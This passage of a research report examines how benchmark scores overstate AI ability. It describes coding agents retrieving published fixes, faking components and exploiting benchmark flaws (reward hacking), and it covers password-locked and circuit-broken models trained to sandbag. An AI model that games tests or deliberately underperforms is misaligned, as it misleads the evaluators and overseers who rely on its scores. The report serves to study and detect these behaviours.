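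Most gaps had a less dramatic cause. In a database task, for example, one agent wrote separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups. Each part worked by itself, so the program passed all the visible tests, but it passed only 35% of the hidden tests because the parts did not work together.

The difference is better understood as the amount by which the visible score overstates the program's quality than as a "reward hacking gap", the term Zhao and colleagues use. They correctly argue that a program which met the specification would pass both sets of tests, but an honest programmer who had not finished the job would have a gap too. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the database program was not a deliberate exploit.

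Stronger models had smaller gaps on SpecBench but generally cheated more on ImpossibleBench. They are better at making the parts of a program work together, which may explain the smaller gaps. They may also be better at finding a way past a test that no program that follows the specification can pass.

Making more of the tests visible cut the gap from 35 points to 9 on the database task but raised it by 25 points on the compiler task. Task size also seemed to matter. The gap at the 90th percentile, which only a tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program length, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

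Hidden tests can also misclassify individual programs. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) held back up to ten tests for each of 154 programming problems. A few honest programs passed every visible test but failed a hidden one because they were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three programs from Claude Code relied on a guess that did not solve the problem in general, but they passed both sets because the tests covered too few kinds of input. Hidden tests of the same kind as the visible ones can miss a shortcut, just as new pictures with the stars and moons in their usual corners would not show whether the network relies on position.

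### Cursor's paired reruns

None of these experiments shows how much of an existing benchmark score depends on a workaround. To find out, researchers need to run the same model on the same tasks twice, once with the workaround available and once without it. This report calls the second run a sealed rerun.

Naman Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, describes such an experiment at Cursor, which makes AI coding tools. The tasks came from SWE-bench Pro and the related SWE-bench Multilingual, which both use real bugs that programmers have already fixed. In the standard harness, agents could search the internet, and some could find the fix in the project's saved history. In the sealed harness, Cursor deleted that history before the agent started and restored it only for scoring. It also blocked internet access, except to sites that supply standard software packages.

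On SWE-bench Pro, the score for Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score for Composer 2.5, Cursor's own model, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the score for the older Claude Opus 4.6 fell by less than one point. Scores generally fell less on SWE-bench Multilingual.

| Model and effort setting | Standard harness | Sealed harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% |
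| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.8% | 80.5% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% |

In the sealed harness, Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6 shrinks from about 15 points to about 6, and Composer 2.5 drops from ahead of Opus 4.6 to behind it. Jain gives no margins of error, so differences of a few points deserve less weight than the large falls on SWE-bench Pro. He also notes that the sizes of the gaps depend on the prompt. Agents tried to cheat more often when the prompt told them to keep working without stopping.

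Cursor sells one of the models it tested, so it is not a neutral tester. It reported the largest fall on SWE-bench Pro for that model, a result it is unlikely to have invented to increase sales. But Cursor also recommends benchmarks built from private code, including its own CursorBench, and may benefit if people stop trusting the public ones.

The reruns also show that counting workarounds is not enough to measure capability. An AI auditor found that Opus 4.8 had retrieved the published fix in 63% of its successes on SWE-bench Pro. Counting those successes as failures would leave a score of about 32%, far below the 73% it scored when it could not retrieve anything. If the model still solved every task it had first solved without retrieval, it could fix about three-quarters of the remaining bugs without looking up the answer, out of those whose fixes it had originally retrieved.

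### Repairing the tasks as well as sealing them

A sealed rerun can be unfair if the tests are faulty. In one SWE-bench Pro task, an agent had to list the applications on a Mac. The hidden test expected the name "Sample", but the instructions did not tell the agent to remove ".app" from "Sample.app". An agent that copied the published fix would pass, while one that followed the instructions would fail.

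In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired this task by adding the missing instruction. None of the systems they tried had solved the original, and all five solved the new version. Overall, they repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. In 141 of the repaired or discarded tasks, the main problem was that the tests depended on something the instructions never mentioned. Cursor's reruns used the unrepaired tasks, so part of the fall in scores on SWE-bench Pro may come from tasks whose tests an agent could hardly pass without seeing the answer.

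The repairs took 23 engineers 404 hours. When an engineer corrected an instruction after an audit, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the published fix wrote a solution from the new text. The researchers kept the correction only if this solution passed the hidden tests. This is a useful way to check that a sealed task can still be solved.

They also sealed the tasks more tightly than Cursor did. During a run, the agent could connect only to the model. Afterwards, the harness applied the agent's changes to a fresh copy of the software and tested them there, so the agent could not gain credit by altering the environment it had worked in.

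Under these conditions, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol 95.5% and Claude Haiku 5.5, the weakest system, 87.2%. Strong agents can therefore solve nearly all of these tasks without internet access or the saved history. On the 51 hardest tasks, scores ranged from 52.9% to 98.0%. These results are not comparable with Cursor's because the tasks and most of the models differ.

During the repairs, a frontier model copied published solutions on 351 tasks that it solved. When the researchers blocked the site it had copied from, the model still solved 237 of those tasks (68%), close to the three-quarters implied by Cursor's figures.

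Another team's repair, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, blocks a list of sites that host code, hides leftover test material and refines 102 tasks, according to Dan and colleagues. With these leaks blocked, one model failed 186 tasks it had passed before and passed only 15 it had failed. Ordinary variation between runs would produce changes in both directions, so chance cannot explain such a lopsided result. But blocking a list of sites is riskier than allowing only the connection to the model, because the list may omit a site that has the answer.

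### New workarounds after the old one closes

Blocking one workaround can lead an agent to use another. Some agents that Dan and colleagues tested could not download a software component they needed, so they made a fake one. Their work passed in the original environment and failed in the fresh copy. Stroke researchers have the same difficulty when a patient with a strapped trunk reaches by raising the shoulder.

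It is hard to know how many shortcuts remain in a benchmark. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, an AI system that searches benchmarks for ways to score highly without doing the tasks. BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks and achieved nearly perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks.

Wang and colleagues then had BenchJack repeatedly find and repair flaws in four of the better-designed benchmarks. The share of tasks it could cheat on fell from nearly 100% to under 10%, and reached zero on two benchmarks within three rounds. Zero only means that BenchJack found no more flaws, and a different agent might still find some. The flaws also show only that cheating is possible, so the nearly perfect scores do not mean that published results on these benchmarks come mostly from cheating.

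Sealing can't stop a model from recalling a fix it may have learned in training. The bugs in SWE-bench Pro and their fixes are older than the models that Dan and colleagues tested, so some of the 99.4% could reflect recall. To rule this out, evaluators need bugs that appeared after the model's training, or old bugs altered so that the remembered fix is wrong.

### Falls that do not show a lack of ability

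Sealing can also take away things that an honest agent needs. Programmers normally consult online documentation and read a project's history to understand why the code looks as it does. *ImpossibleBench* found that hiding the tests from agents cut cheating almost to zero but also made the agents do worse on the original, possible tasks. Read-only access to the tests restored honest performance, though it left some ways to cheat. Jain likewise accepts that internet access can be part of the job on some tests.

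Opus 4.6 lost less than a point under the same restrictions in Cursor's reruns, which is some evidence that added difficulty from the sealed harness was not the main problem. If the harness had made the tasks much harder for every model, Opus 4.6 should have lost more. The argument is not conclusive, because a newer model may make better use of documentation, and losing access to it could then lower that model's score more even if it had taken no shortcuts.

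A model may also have the ability but fail to use it under the new conditions. BERT could tell subjects from objects, yet it scored 0% on the HANS cases where the difference mattered. The horse Hans strained to see the questioner when he wore blinders, and an agent might similarly spend much of its time looking for an answer it can no longer reach. More practice, a clearer prompt or more time might then recover some of the lost score.

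A score that holds up after the evaluator removes every known workaround is usually stronger evidence than a score that falls. A model that still fixes the bug has a way to do it without those workarounds, though the evaluator may still have to rule out memorization. If the model fails, the evaluator needs another comparison to find out why.

| Comparison | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
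|---|---|---|
| The same model on the same tasks, with the workaround open and closed | A difference between models or tasks as the cause of the fall | The loss of honest tools |
| An older model that rarely used the workaround, under the same seal | The seal making the tasks much harder for every model | The newer model making better honest use of the tools |
| Tasks with no published answer, with and without the seal | The loss of tools as a major cause, if the scores stay the same | Whether those tasks need the same tools as the original ones |
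| Several runs under unchanged conditions | Chance variation, if the fall is much larger than the usual differences | Any systematic effect of the seal |
| Altered questions on which the shortcut gives a particular wrong answer | General confusion, if the model gives that answer consistently | Whether training or a better prompt would bring out the ability |
| A person solving the task from the instructions alone | A task that nobody can pass honestly | Whether the model had enough time and suitable tools |

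Cursor's experiment made the first two comparisons, and adding the third would be useful. If Opus 4.8 lost 14 points on bugs with published fixes and 2 on equally difficult bugs without them, the missing answers would account for about 12 points of the fall. If it lost 14 points on both, the published fixes would explain little of the fall, and the sealed score would mostly reflect how much the model relied on its tools.

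## Looking inside the model for the method it uses

Neither a sealed harness nor a transcript can rule out that a model remembered a published fix, as in Gui's video decoder task. Researchers with access to a model's parameters can look for signs of recall in its computation. They have had some success with tiny networks and with larger ones answering short questions, though they still disagree about how to interpret even the tiny networks.

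### Reading the computation and changing it

A language model converts text into lists of numbers and transforms them in a series of layers to produce the next word. The simplest way to study these numbers is with a probe, a formula fitted to predict some fact from them, such as whether a sentence is about the past. If the probe predicts well, the numbers contain that information, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the model may not use it.

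To find out which method a model uses, researchers have to trace the steps that lead to an answer and then interfere with them. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The researchers first trained a substitute that approximates the model's calculations with 30 million "features". Each feature is active only some of the time, and people can often recognise what activates it, such as references to Texas. For a given question, they mapped which features activated which others on the way to the answer. Because the map describes the substitute, they then tested it by suppressing or replacing features in the real model.

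One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Haiku answered Austin, which it could have worked out in two steps or remembered from a similar sentence. According to the map, "Dallas" activated "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together led to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered Sacramento, so the intermediate step did affect the answer. They also found a shortcut operating alongside the two steps. A model may therefore both reason and remember when answering a single question.

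### Adding on a clock face

Small networks are easier to analyse. Researchers often train them on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network on 30% of all pairs of numbers from a "clock" with 113 numbers. The network soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%.

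By then the network had learned a general method. It placed each number on a circle and added the angles. On an ordinary clock, for example, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. These add up to 390°, which is one full turn plus 30°, or 1 o'clock. The network used five such circles at once, with the numbers in a different order on each. Removing these circles reduced its performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of the possible circles slightly improved it.

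On the training pairs, the network scored 100% both when it was memorising and when it was adding angles. The internal measurements showed that the general method was forming well before the score on new pairs jumped. That score jumped when training removed the memorised answers, so someone who watched only the score would have dated the new ability too late.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on 59 numbers and described a second method in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They called the angle method Clock and the new one Pizza. In Pizza, the network takes the midpoint of the straight line between the two numbers. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can work out the sum from that line. This table applies both methods to a 12-hour clock with a radius of 1.

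| Addition | Clock: total angle | Pizza: direction of the midpoint | Pizza: distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 = 4 | 120° | towards 2 | 1.00 |
| 1 + 3 = 4 | 120° | towards 2 | 0.87 |
| 12 + 4 = 4 | 480°, same as 120° | towards 2 | 0.50 |
| 10 + 6 = 4 | 480°, same as 120° | towards 8 | 0.50 |
| 11 + 5 = 4 | 480°, same as 120° | none | 0.00 |

The first four midpoints lie on the line from 2 to 8, which stands for a sum of 4. In the last row, the two numbers are opposite each other, so the midpoint is the centre, where all the lines cross. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is also the centre, so the network cannot distinguish 11 + 5 from 1 + 7, although the second sum is 8. Using several circles gets around this, because numbers that are opposite on one are not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a Pizza network with one circle, its accuracy was 32.8%, and with three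 it was 91.4%.

Complete networks of both kinds scored 100% on pairs they had not seen in training, so an ordinary test could not distinguish them. Zhong and colleagues instead measured how strongly each network favoured the correct answer. This should depend on the distance between the two numbers in Pizza, as in the last column of the table, but not in Clock. On a scale from 0 (distance explains all of the variation) to 1 (distance explains none of it), their typical Pizza network scored 0.17 and their typical Clock network 0.85.

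That demonstration that equal scores can hide different algorithms is now disputed. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded the same two trained networks and analysed their neurons in groups instead of one at a time. They found the midpoint pattern in both, including the supposed Clock network. They conclude that the two designs learn the same algorithm and that Clock does not arise naturally in such networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also describes a single abstract method behind Clock and Pizza networks, despite low-level differences between them.

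The difference that Zhong and colleagues measured in the outputs remains, so part of the disagreement is about how different two computations must be to count as two algorithms. Nanda and colleagues' network is the safer example for an evaluator because memorising the pairs and adding the angles are clearly different methods, and testing on pairs outside the training data reveals the difference.

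### How language models add

Language models do not seem to add numbers the way children learn to at school. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Haiku calculated 36 + 59. One route estimated that the answer was near 92. Another used the last digits to get the answer's final digit, much as a person remembers that 6 + 9 ends in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which was the model's answer.

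When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. They traced that answer too and found the same features as before. Haiku's explanation was a good description of how people add, and it probably came from people's explanations. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, but learns to do arithmetic by a separate process.

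*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) also argues that language models add with a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each favour some answers. It classifies one neuron, for example, by whether the result is between 4 and 6 and whether it fits the pattern 005. No single rule like this can add two numbers, but enough of them together can make the right answer the most likely one. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found numbers arranged along a helix in three mid-sized models and proposed instead that these models add by a version of the Clock method. The two accounts may be partly compatible, since a rule that applies to numbers ending in 6 repeats every ten numbers, as a position on a circle of ten does.

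In a test of addition, a bag of heuristics is the model's way of adding rather than a workaround, if the rules cover the sums that matter. Haiku's rule for 6 and 9 applies more widely than a memorised answer to 36 + 59 would. The same feature was active when the model predicted times in a table of astronomical measurements, and when it worked out that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* was published in 1995. After the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

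Other heuristics fail on some inputs. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, 2025) reports that language models add from left to right and look only one digit ahead to decide whether to carry. In 147 + 255, the hundreds digits add up to 3 and the tens digits to 9, so there seems to be nothing to carry, and the model starts its answer with a 3. But the 7 and the 5 carry a 1 into the tens, which then carry a 1 into the hundreds, so the correct answer is 402. In tests of four models, the errors occurred precisely where looking one digit ahead was not enough.

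A set of random sums might contain few such cases, and the score would then overstate how well the models add. Here, the researchers knew which sums to test because they knew the method. Knowing the method is more useful to an evaluator than the label "heuristic", which applies equally to Haiku's fairly general rule and to this one.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

A model can also be very accurate without having learned the law that produced its data. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes a model that predicted planets' paths very well. To test whether it had learned Newtonian mechanics, the researchers gave it a small amount of information about a new task and examined how it extrapolated. A model that had learned Newton's laws should predict the force on a planet well, including that the force falls to a quarter when the distance from the sun doubles. This model's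 predicted forces fitted a nonsensical formula instead.

The researchers call this test an inductive bias probe. It doesn't require interpreting neurons, and it seems to measure something useful, because models that did better on it also did better when fine-tuned for new tasks that depended on the same laws.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) examined why the model had failed. The model had received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate codes, with no indication that neighbouring codes stood for neighbouring places, and had learned only a blurred map of space. Liu and colleagues trained new models on simplified orbits, using ordinary coordinates with some noise added, and then used probes to look for two kinds of information, with a score of 1 meaning a perfect fit.

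| Positions the model could use | Fit for the force | Fit for the shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With only two positions as input, the model represented the force almost perfectly, as Newton's method requires. With 100, it represented the ellipse, which is Kepler's description of an orbit, and apparently continued the curve. The ellipse models predicted positions more accurately over long periods because noise affected them less.

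The ellipse method works well for predicting where a single planet will be next month. It would presumably fail if a second star passed by and bent the planet's path, so a high score on ordinary orbits does not support the claim that the model has learned gravity. Probes show that the model's activations contain the shape of the orbit, but researchers would still have to change that information and see the predictions change with it to know that the model uses it.

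### Several explanations for one network

Even interventions may not identify a single method. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions. The networks were small enough to list every candidate explanation and check it against the usual criteria. They found that several parts of a network could reproduce its behaviour, that one part could have more than one interpretation, and that several algorithms passed the causal tests for the same network.

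This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to find the one true algorithm in a model with billions of parameters, but an evaluator often has a narrower question. Suppose two explanations of a program repair differ on how the model represents a loop, but both predict that its patch will change if someone alters the fault. The evaluator may not need to choose between them. If one instead predicts that the model will write the published fix regardless, the evaluator can test that by altering the fault. An explanation that has predicted new answers, as the one-digit lookahead did, deserves much more confidence than one that only fits the answers already collected.

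### Comparing a model before and after its score rises

The evidence so far concerns how a model produces an answer. To explain a higher score, researchers also need to compare the old model with the new one, and the internal evidence for that comparison is weaker. Barez and colleagues describe methods that look for features present in only one version. These methods can give a false positive when training has only changed how the model represents an existing feature. The parts of a network that carry out an algorithm can also change while the ability stays the same. An internal change alone therefore does not show a capability gain, and Barez and colleagues call it an open question which jumps in performance reflect real changes in a model's mechanisms.

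*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined a Qwen mathematics model that had improved on MATH-500, an older set of problems, after reinforcement learning with rewards that did not depend on good reasoning. The researchers suspected that the model was retrieving answers it had memorised earlier. By copying internal values from the new version into the old one, they located the main trigger for this retrieval in layers 18 to 20. They then tested the model while trying to suppress the retrieval. A probe flagged questions on which the model seemed to be relying on memory, and the researchers halved the activity of 50 neurons for those questions.

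They applied this to 128 problems that the model had got wrong before the training and right afterwards. The probe flagged 79 of them, and the model lost 19 of its 128 correct answers, which lowered its accuracy to 85%. Its scores on two newer problem sets, AIME-2025 and LiveMathBench, stayed at 30% and 21%.

The probe flagged none of the questions in those two sets, so the researchers never altered the model while it answered them. The unchanged scores therefore show that the probe is selective, but not that weakening the neurons leaves honest reasoning intact. A cruder experiment is better evidence for that. When Yan and colleagues restored part of layers 18 to 20 to its state before the training, accuracy on suspect MATH-500 problems fell from 98% to 86%, while accuracy on LiveMathBench problems did not change.

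The 19 lost answers probably depended on memory. The other 109 are harder to classify, since Yan and colleagues found that the memorised answers were partly spread across other layers. They saw the same pattern in a smaller Qwen2.5 model, but they limit the finding to that model family. Still, this approach could address memorisation, which deleting files and blocking websites cannot.

The main difficulty is scaling this analysis up. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were among the successes. Those prompts were mostly a sentence or two long, whereas an agent repairing a program may produce thousands of words and run dozens of commands. Barez and colleagues still listed frontier models among the field's limits in November 2026. Some researchers have responded by choosing smaller targets. In the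 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the speaker describes a team that now judges its methods by measurable tasks on current models. The speaker cites as an influential example Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested, which is a much narrower question than how a model repaired a program.

Outside evaluators usually can't access a commercial model's parameters, but they can base test questions on what others find in open models. For example, an evaluator who suspects that a model looks only one digit ahead when adding can give it 147 + 255.

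## The view that a score is only a lower bound: eliciting what a model can do

On this view, a score is a lower bound on what a model can do, because a model that can repair a program may still fail when the prompt is unclear or its time runs out. Similarly, a stroke patient who can straighten the elbow may still lean instead, out of habit. More work on elicitation might therefore raise the model's score. But the score is a lower bound only if the model passed without workarounds, so evaluators have to deal with those first.

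In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues accept, as Harding and Sharadin do, that a model can have a capability without showing it under all conditions. But the prompt that brings it out must be reasonable, meaning that it doesn't supply the ability itself. In a test of translating French words, it is reasonable to ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but not to paste in a French dictionary. Such a capability is hidden from an evaluator who doesn't know which prompt would bring it out.

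Most of the reasons a model scores below its ability are mundane. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a finding that some models gave worse answers to users who described themselves as uneducated. A model may also lack a tool it needs, such as a way to run code, or have too few attempts. It may refuse the task, like the model in the British institute's hacking exercises that submitted apologies instead of answers. The most worrying reason is sandbagging, which means underperforming on a test, either deliberately or because of training. A developer could train a model to sandbag to mislead outside testers, much as Volkswagen hid its cars' emissions.

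Two models' scores are comparable only if the evaluators worked equally hard to elicit what each model can do. If last year's model got one attempt at each faulty program, this year's gets five, and the score rises from 40 to 60, some of that rise may come from the extra attempts.

### How much the harness matters

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. Papers often present gains of 2 to 4 points as meaningful advances, so a reader unaware that the harness had changed could take this 9.5-point difference as evidence of a better model.

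In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) point out that most such comparisons rely on a single run, although ten identical runs can differ by up to 6 points. They ran seven models in three widely used harnesses and repeated runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard programming tasks, a median of 13% of outcomes changed, both when they switched harnesses and when they reran the same one.

There were exceptions. The harness OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model, apparently because it didn't continue answers that had reached the length limit. But it led one of the others by 14 points with a DeepSeek model.

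Dan and colleagues also found that the harness had a small effect on success in their repaired version of SWE-bench Pro. With three open-weight models, the choice of harness explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. The harness had a larger effect on the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) used. One model used twice as many tokens per solved task in one harness as in another.

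These findings are compatible if the popular harnesses now all do the basics well. A badly connected harness can still hide most of what a model can do. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. A harness can also raise a score by making a workaround available. When Liu and Han allowed web access in early runs, the DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix in 71% of their attempts.

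Giving every model the same harness doesn't guarantee equal elicitation, because the best harness depends on the model. *SciWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific work, compared four models in two harnesses and found that neither harness was consistently better. Suppose an old model scores 40% in harness A and 52% in harness B, while a new one scores 50% and 51%. The new model leads by ten points in A but trails by one in B. Comparing the old model in A with the new one in B would show a gain of eleven points, even though the old model's best score is higher than the new model's. Running both models several times in each harness would prevent this mistake.

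### Larger budgets and repeated attempts

The amount of computation matters much more on some tests than on others. In a UK AISI study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave frontier models far more tokens than usual. The gains here are averages over six models.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
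|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| SWE-bench Pro (software repair) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The first two gains varied widely between models. The FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, so 11.7 points equals between one and two more solved problems. Still, newer models generally made better use of large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while later ones mostly kept improving. A test with a small budget can therefore understate progress between generations, even if every model has the same budget. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models over a wide range of budgets.

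They also let models submit up to 999 answers to a task and counted the task as solved if any answer was right. From the first submission to the best one, average performance rose by 6 to 17 points, depending on the benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25.2 points when the models were told whether each answer was correct and 9.3 points when they were not.

Whether the extra attempts should count depends on who will use the answers. An intruder trying to break into a machine finds out immediately whether an attempt has worked, so the best of many attempts is a sensible measure of risk. A patient with ten different medical answers may not be able to tell which is right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

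### Building a model with a known hidden ability

With an ordinary model, nobody knows how much ability remains hidden, so nobody can tell whether an elicitation method has found all of it. Greenblatt and colleagues solved this problem by hiding an ability themselves. They made what they call password-locked models as follows:

1. Choose a strong model and a much weaker one, and collect answers from both to the same kinds of question.
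2. Train the strong model to give strong answers when a password appears in the prompt, and to imitate the weak model's answers when it doesn't.
3. Test the model with the password to measure its real ability, and without it to measure the ability it shows.
4. Try to elicit the hidden ability without using the password, and test again.

The result is usually a share of the gap:

recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

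If a model scores 20% when locked, 70% with the password and 60% after elicitation, the method has recovered 40 of the 50 missing points, or 80%.

Fine-tuning on good demonstrations recovered most of the hidden ability. A single demonstration was often enough for tasks with long answers, such as writing code, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Demonstrations from a mediocre model recovered only part of the ability, however many the researchers used. Reinforcement learning often worked too, but only if the locked model sometimes gave correct answers for training to reward. One locked model rarely did, because it imitated a partner that was very bad at mathematics.

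### Disagreement about the best method

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on locked models. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden ability in that study, although only fine-tuning worked for writing code. Steering, which changes a model's internal values while it runs, failed. The 2025 study also introduced a harder kind of model, called circuit-broken, whose extra training disrupts its internal representations when the password is absent.

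The UK institute and its partners then tested whether evaluators could identify sandbagging models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which a red team prepared five models for a blue team to investigate. Two of the models underperformed unless given a password, Cedar on many tasks and Oak only on hacking challenges. The red team also gave some models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the blue team.

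The blue team first read transcripts, tried different prompts and used probes to look for signs of deception inside the models. It classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". One of the honest models was a copy of the blue team's trusted comparison model, with extra layers that did nothing. Once the blue team could also train the models, it classified two of the five correctly.

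Training on one correct demonstration was much better at unlocking models than this result suggests. It brought out all of Cedar's hidden ability. The blue team ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking challenges during the contest, but it worked there too when tried afterward. Training on other tasks did not unlock Oak. Greenblatt and colleagues had seen unlocking spread from one subject to another, but mainly when the model held back on both. An evaluator worried about a particular ability should therefore use demonstrations of that ability.

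Le and colleagues challenged the finding that steering fails. They found a direction in a model's activations that separated honest answers from answers where it held back, then set the activations along that direction to their honest value. On multiple-choice science questions, this recovered 94% to 101% of the gap in eleven locked models, about as much as fine-tuning, while changes in random directions recovered almost nothing.

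This steering method's weakness is its need for examples of honest behaviour, which in these experiments came from using the password. When the researchers built the honest comparison without the password, recovery on a test of hazardous knowledge was only about 28%. Fine-tuning needs correct demonstrations but no password, so it is still easier for an outside evaluator to use. On the circuit-broken models that Le and colleagues built, fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the gap and steering recovered nothing.

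In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) measured which attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one word to another, were active together. They found that groups of heads became less closely linked when a model held back. Turning off the heads that had lost the most links recovered some ability, more on average than turning off random heads did. Training small adjustments to those heads recovered even more.

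They tested this method and several others on two password-locked models from *The Elicitation Game*:

| Method | Accuracy, base model | Accuracy, instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% |
| Beginning the answer for the model | 57.0% | 50.3% |
| Trained adjustments to selected heads | 52.3% | 51.6% |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on | 39.2% | 21.5% |
| Fine-tuning all parameters | 28.2% | 17.8% |
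| Adding random noise to the parameters | 15.6% | 15.5% |

Putting five examples in the prompt worked about as well as the new method on one model and better on the other. The weak results for fine-tuning are harder to explain, since Le and colleagues found that it recovered at least 90% of the gap in their locked models. The disagreement partly reverses on circuit-broken models, where fine-tuning all parameters reached 58.4% on the base version used by Niyigaba and colleagues, while Le and colleagues recovered little from theirs.

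Differences between the models probably explain some of this. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that they made no special effort to build locks that resist prompting, so a prompt that opens one of their locks may not open a better one. Prompting barely helped with Cedar, which had learned to imitate the weak model's full range of likely answers. How researchers fine-tune also matters. In the experiments by Niyigaba and colleagues, results for the locked base model had a standard deviation of 17 points over five runs, which suggests that other settings or more demonstrations might have worked better, so a poor result for an elicitation method is also only a lower bound on what that method can do.

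Fine-tuning on good demonstrations of the task has the best overall record, but it is not reliable enough to be the only method. Prompting takes little effort and is worth trying first, although its failure is only weak evidence that the model lacks the capability.

### Revealing an ability or teaching it

Fine-tuning may teach a model the skill that the evaluator meant to reveal. Oak's score on the hacking challenges rose by about 35 points after training on one demonstration, but giving it the password raised its score by only 13. The other 22 points can't have come from removing the lock. Some may reflect existing ability that the password didn't bring out, and some may reflect new ability. The blue team also kept whichever stage of training scored highest on the evaluation, which favours lucky results.

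Honest models improved as well. One gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and the trusted comparison model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. An evaluator who treated every large gain as proof of sandbagging would accuse honest models.

Training meant to elicit a capability can instead teach a model a workaround. In noughts and crosses, most models scored nearly 100% after training on one winning game. Their opponent always responded in the same way, so they could win every time by repeating the moves in the demonstration.

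Several controls help to separate revealing from teaching:

- *Weak demonstrations.* Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on answers from a mediocre model, and the locked models ended up better than the model they were copying. They are unlikely to have learned the extra ability from its answers.
- *Demonstrations from another subject.* If training on algebra also restores performance in geometry, the demonstrations can't have supplied all the geometry.
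- *An honest comparison model.* If the same training raises an honest model's score by 10 points, a similar gain in the suspect model is weak evidence of a lock.
- *A fixed internal change.* Le and colleagues set the same internal values for every question. This could release answers that the model already knew, but it could hardly supply hundreds of different ones.

None of these is conclusive alone. General habits, such as checking one's work, could carry over from algebra to geometry even if the model had only just learned them. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that fine-tuning can also teach a model behaviour it would not have produced by itself. Comparing many attempts before and after training (pass@k) provides another kind of evidence, but researchers dispute how to interpret it.

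Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much useful information training adds. Accuracy can't show this, since two models may start with the same score and finish with the same score even if only one had the ability all along. Their measure uses "surprise", which is low when a model gives the correct answer a high probability. The surprise for each training example is recorded before the model learns from it:

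information absorbed = total surprise on n training examples − n × average surprise on new examples after training

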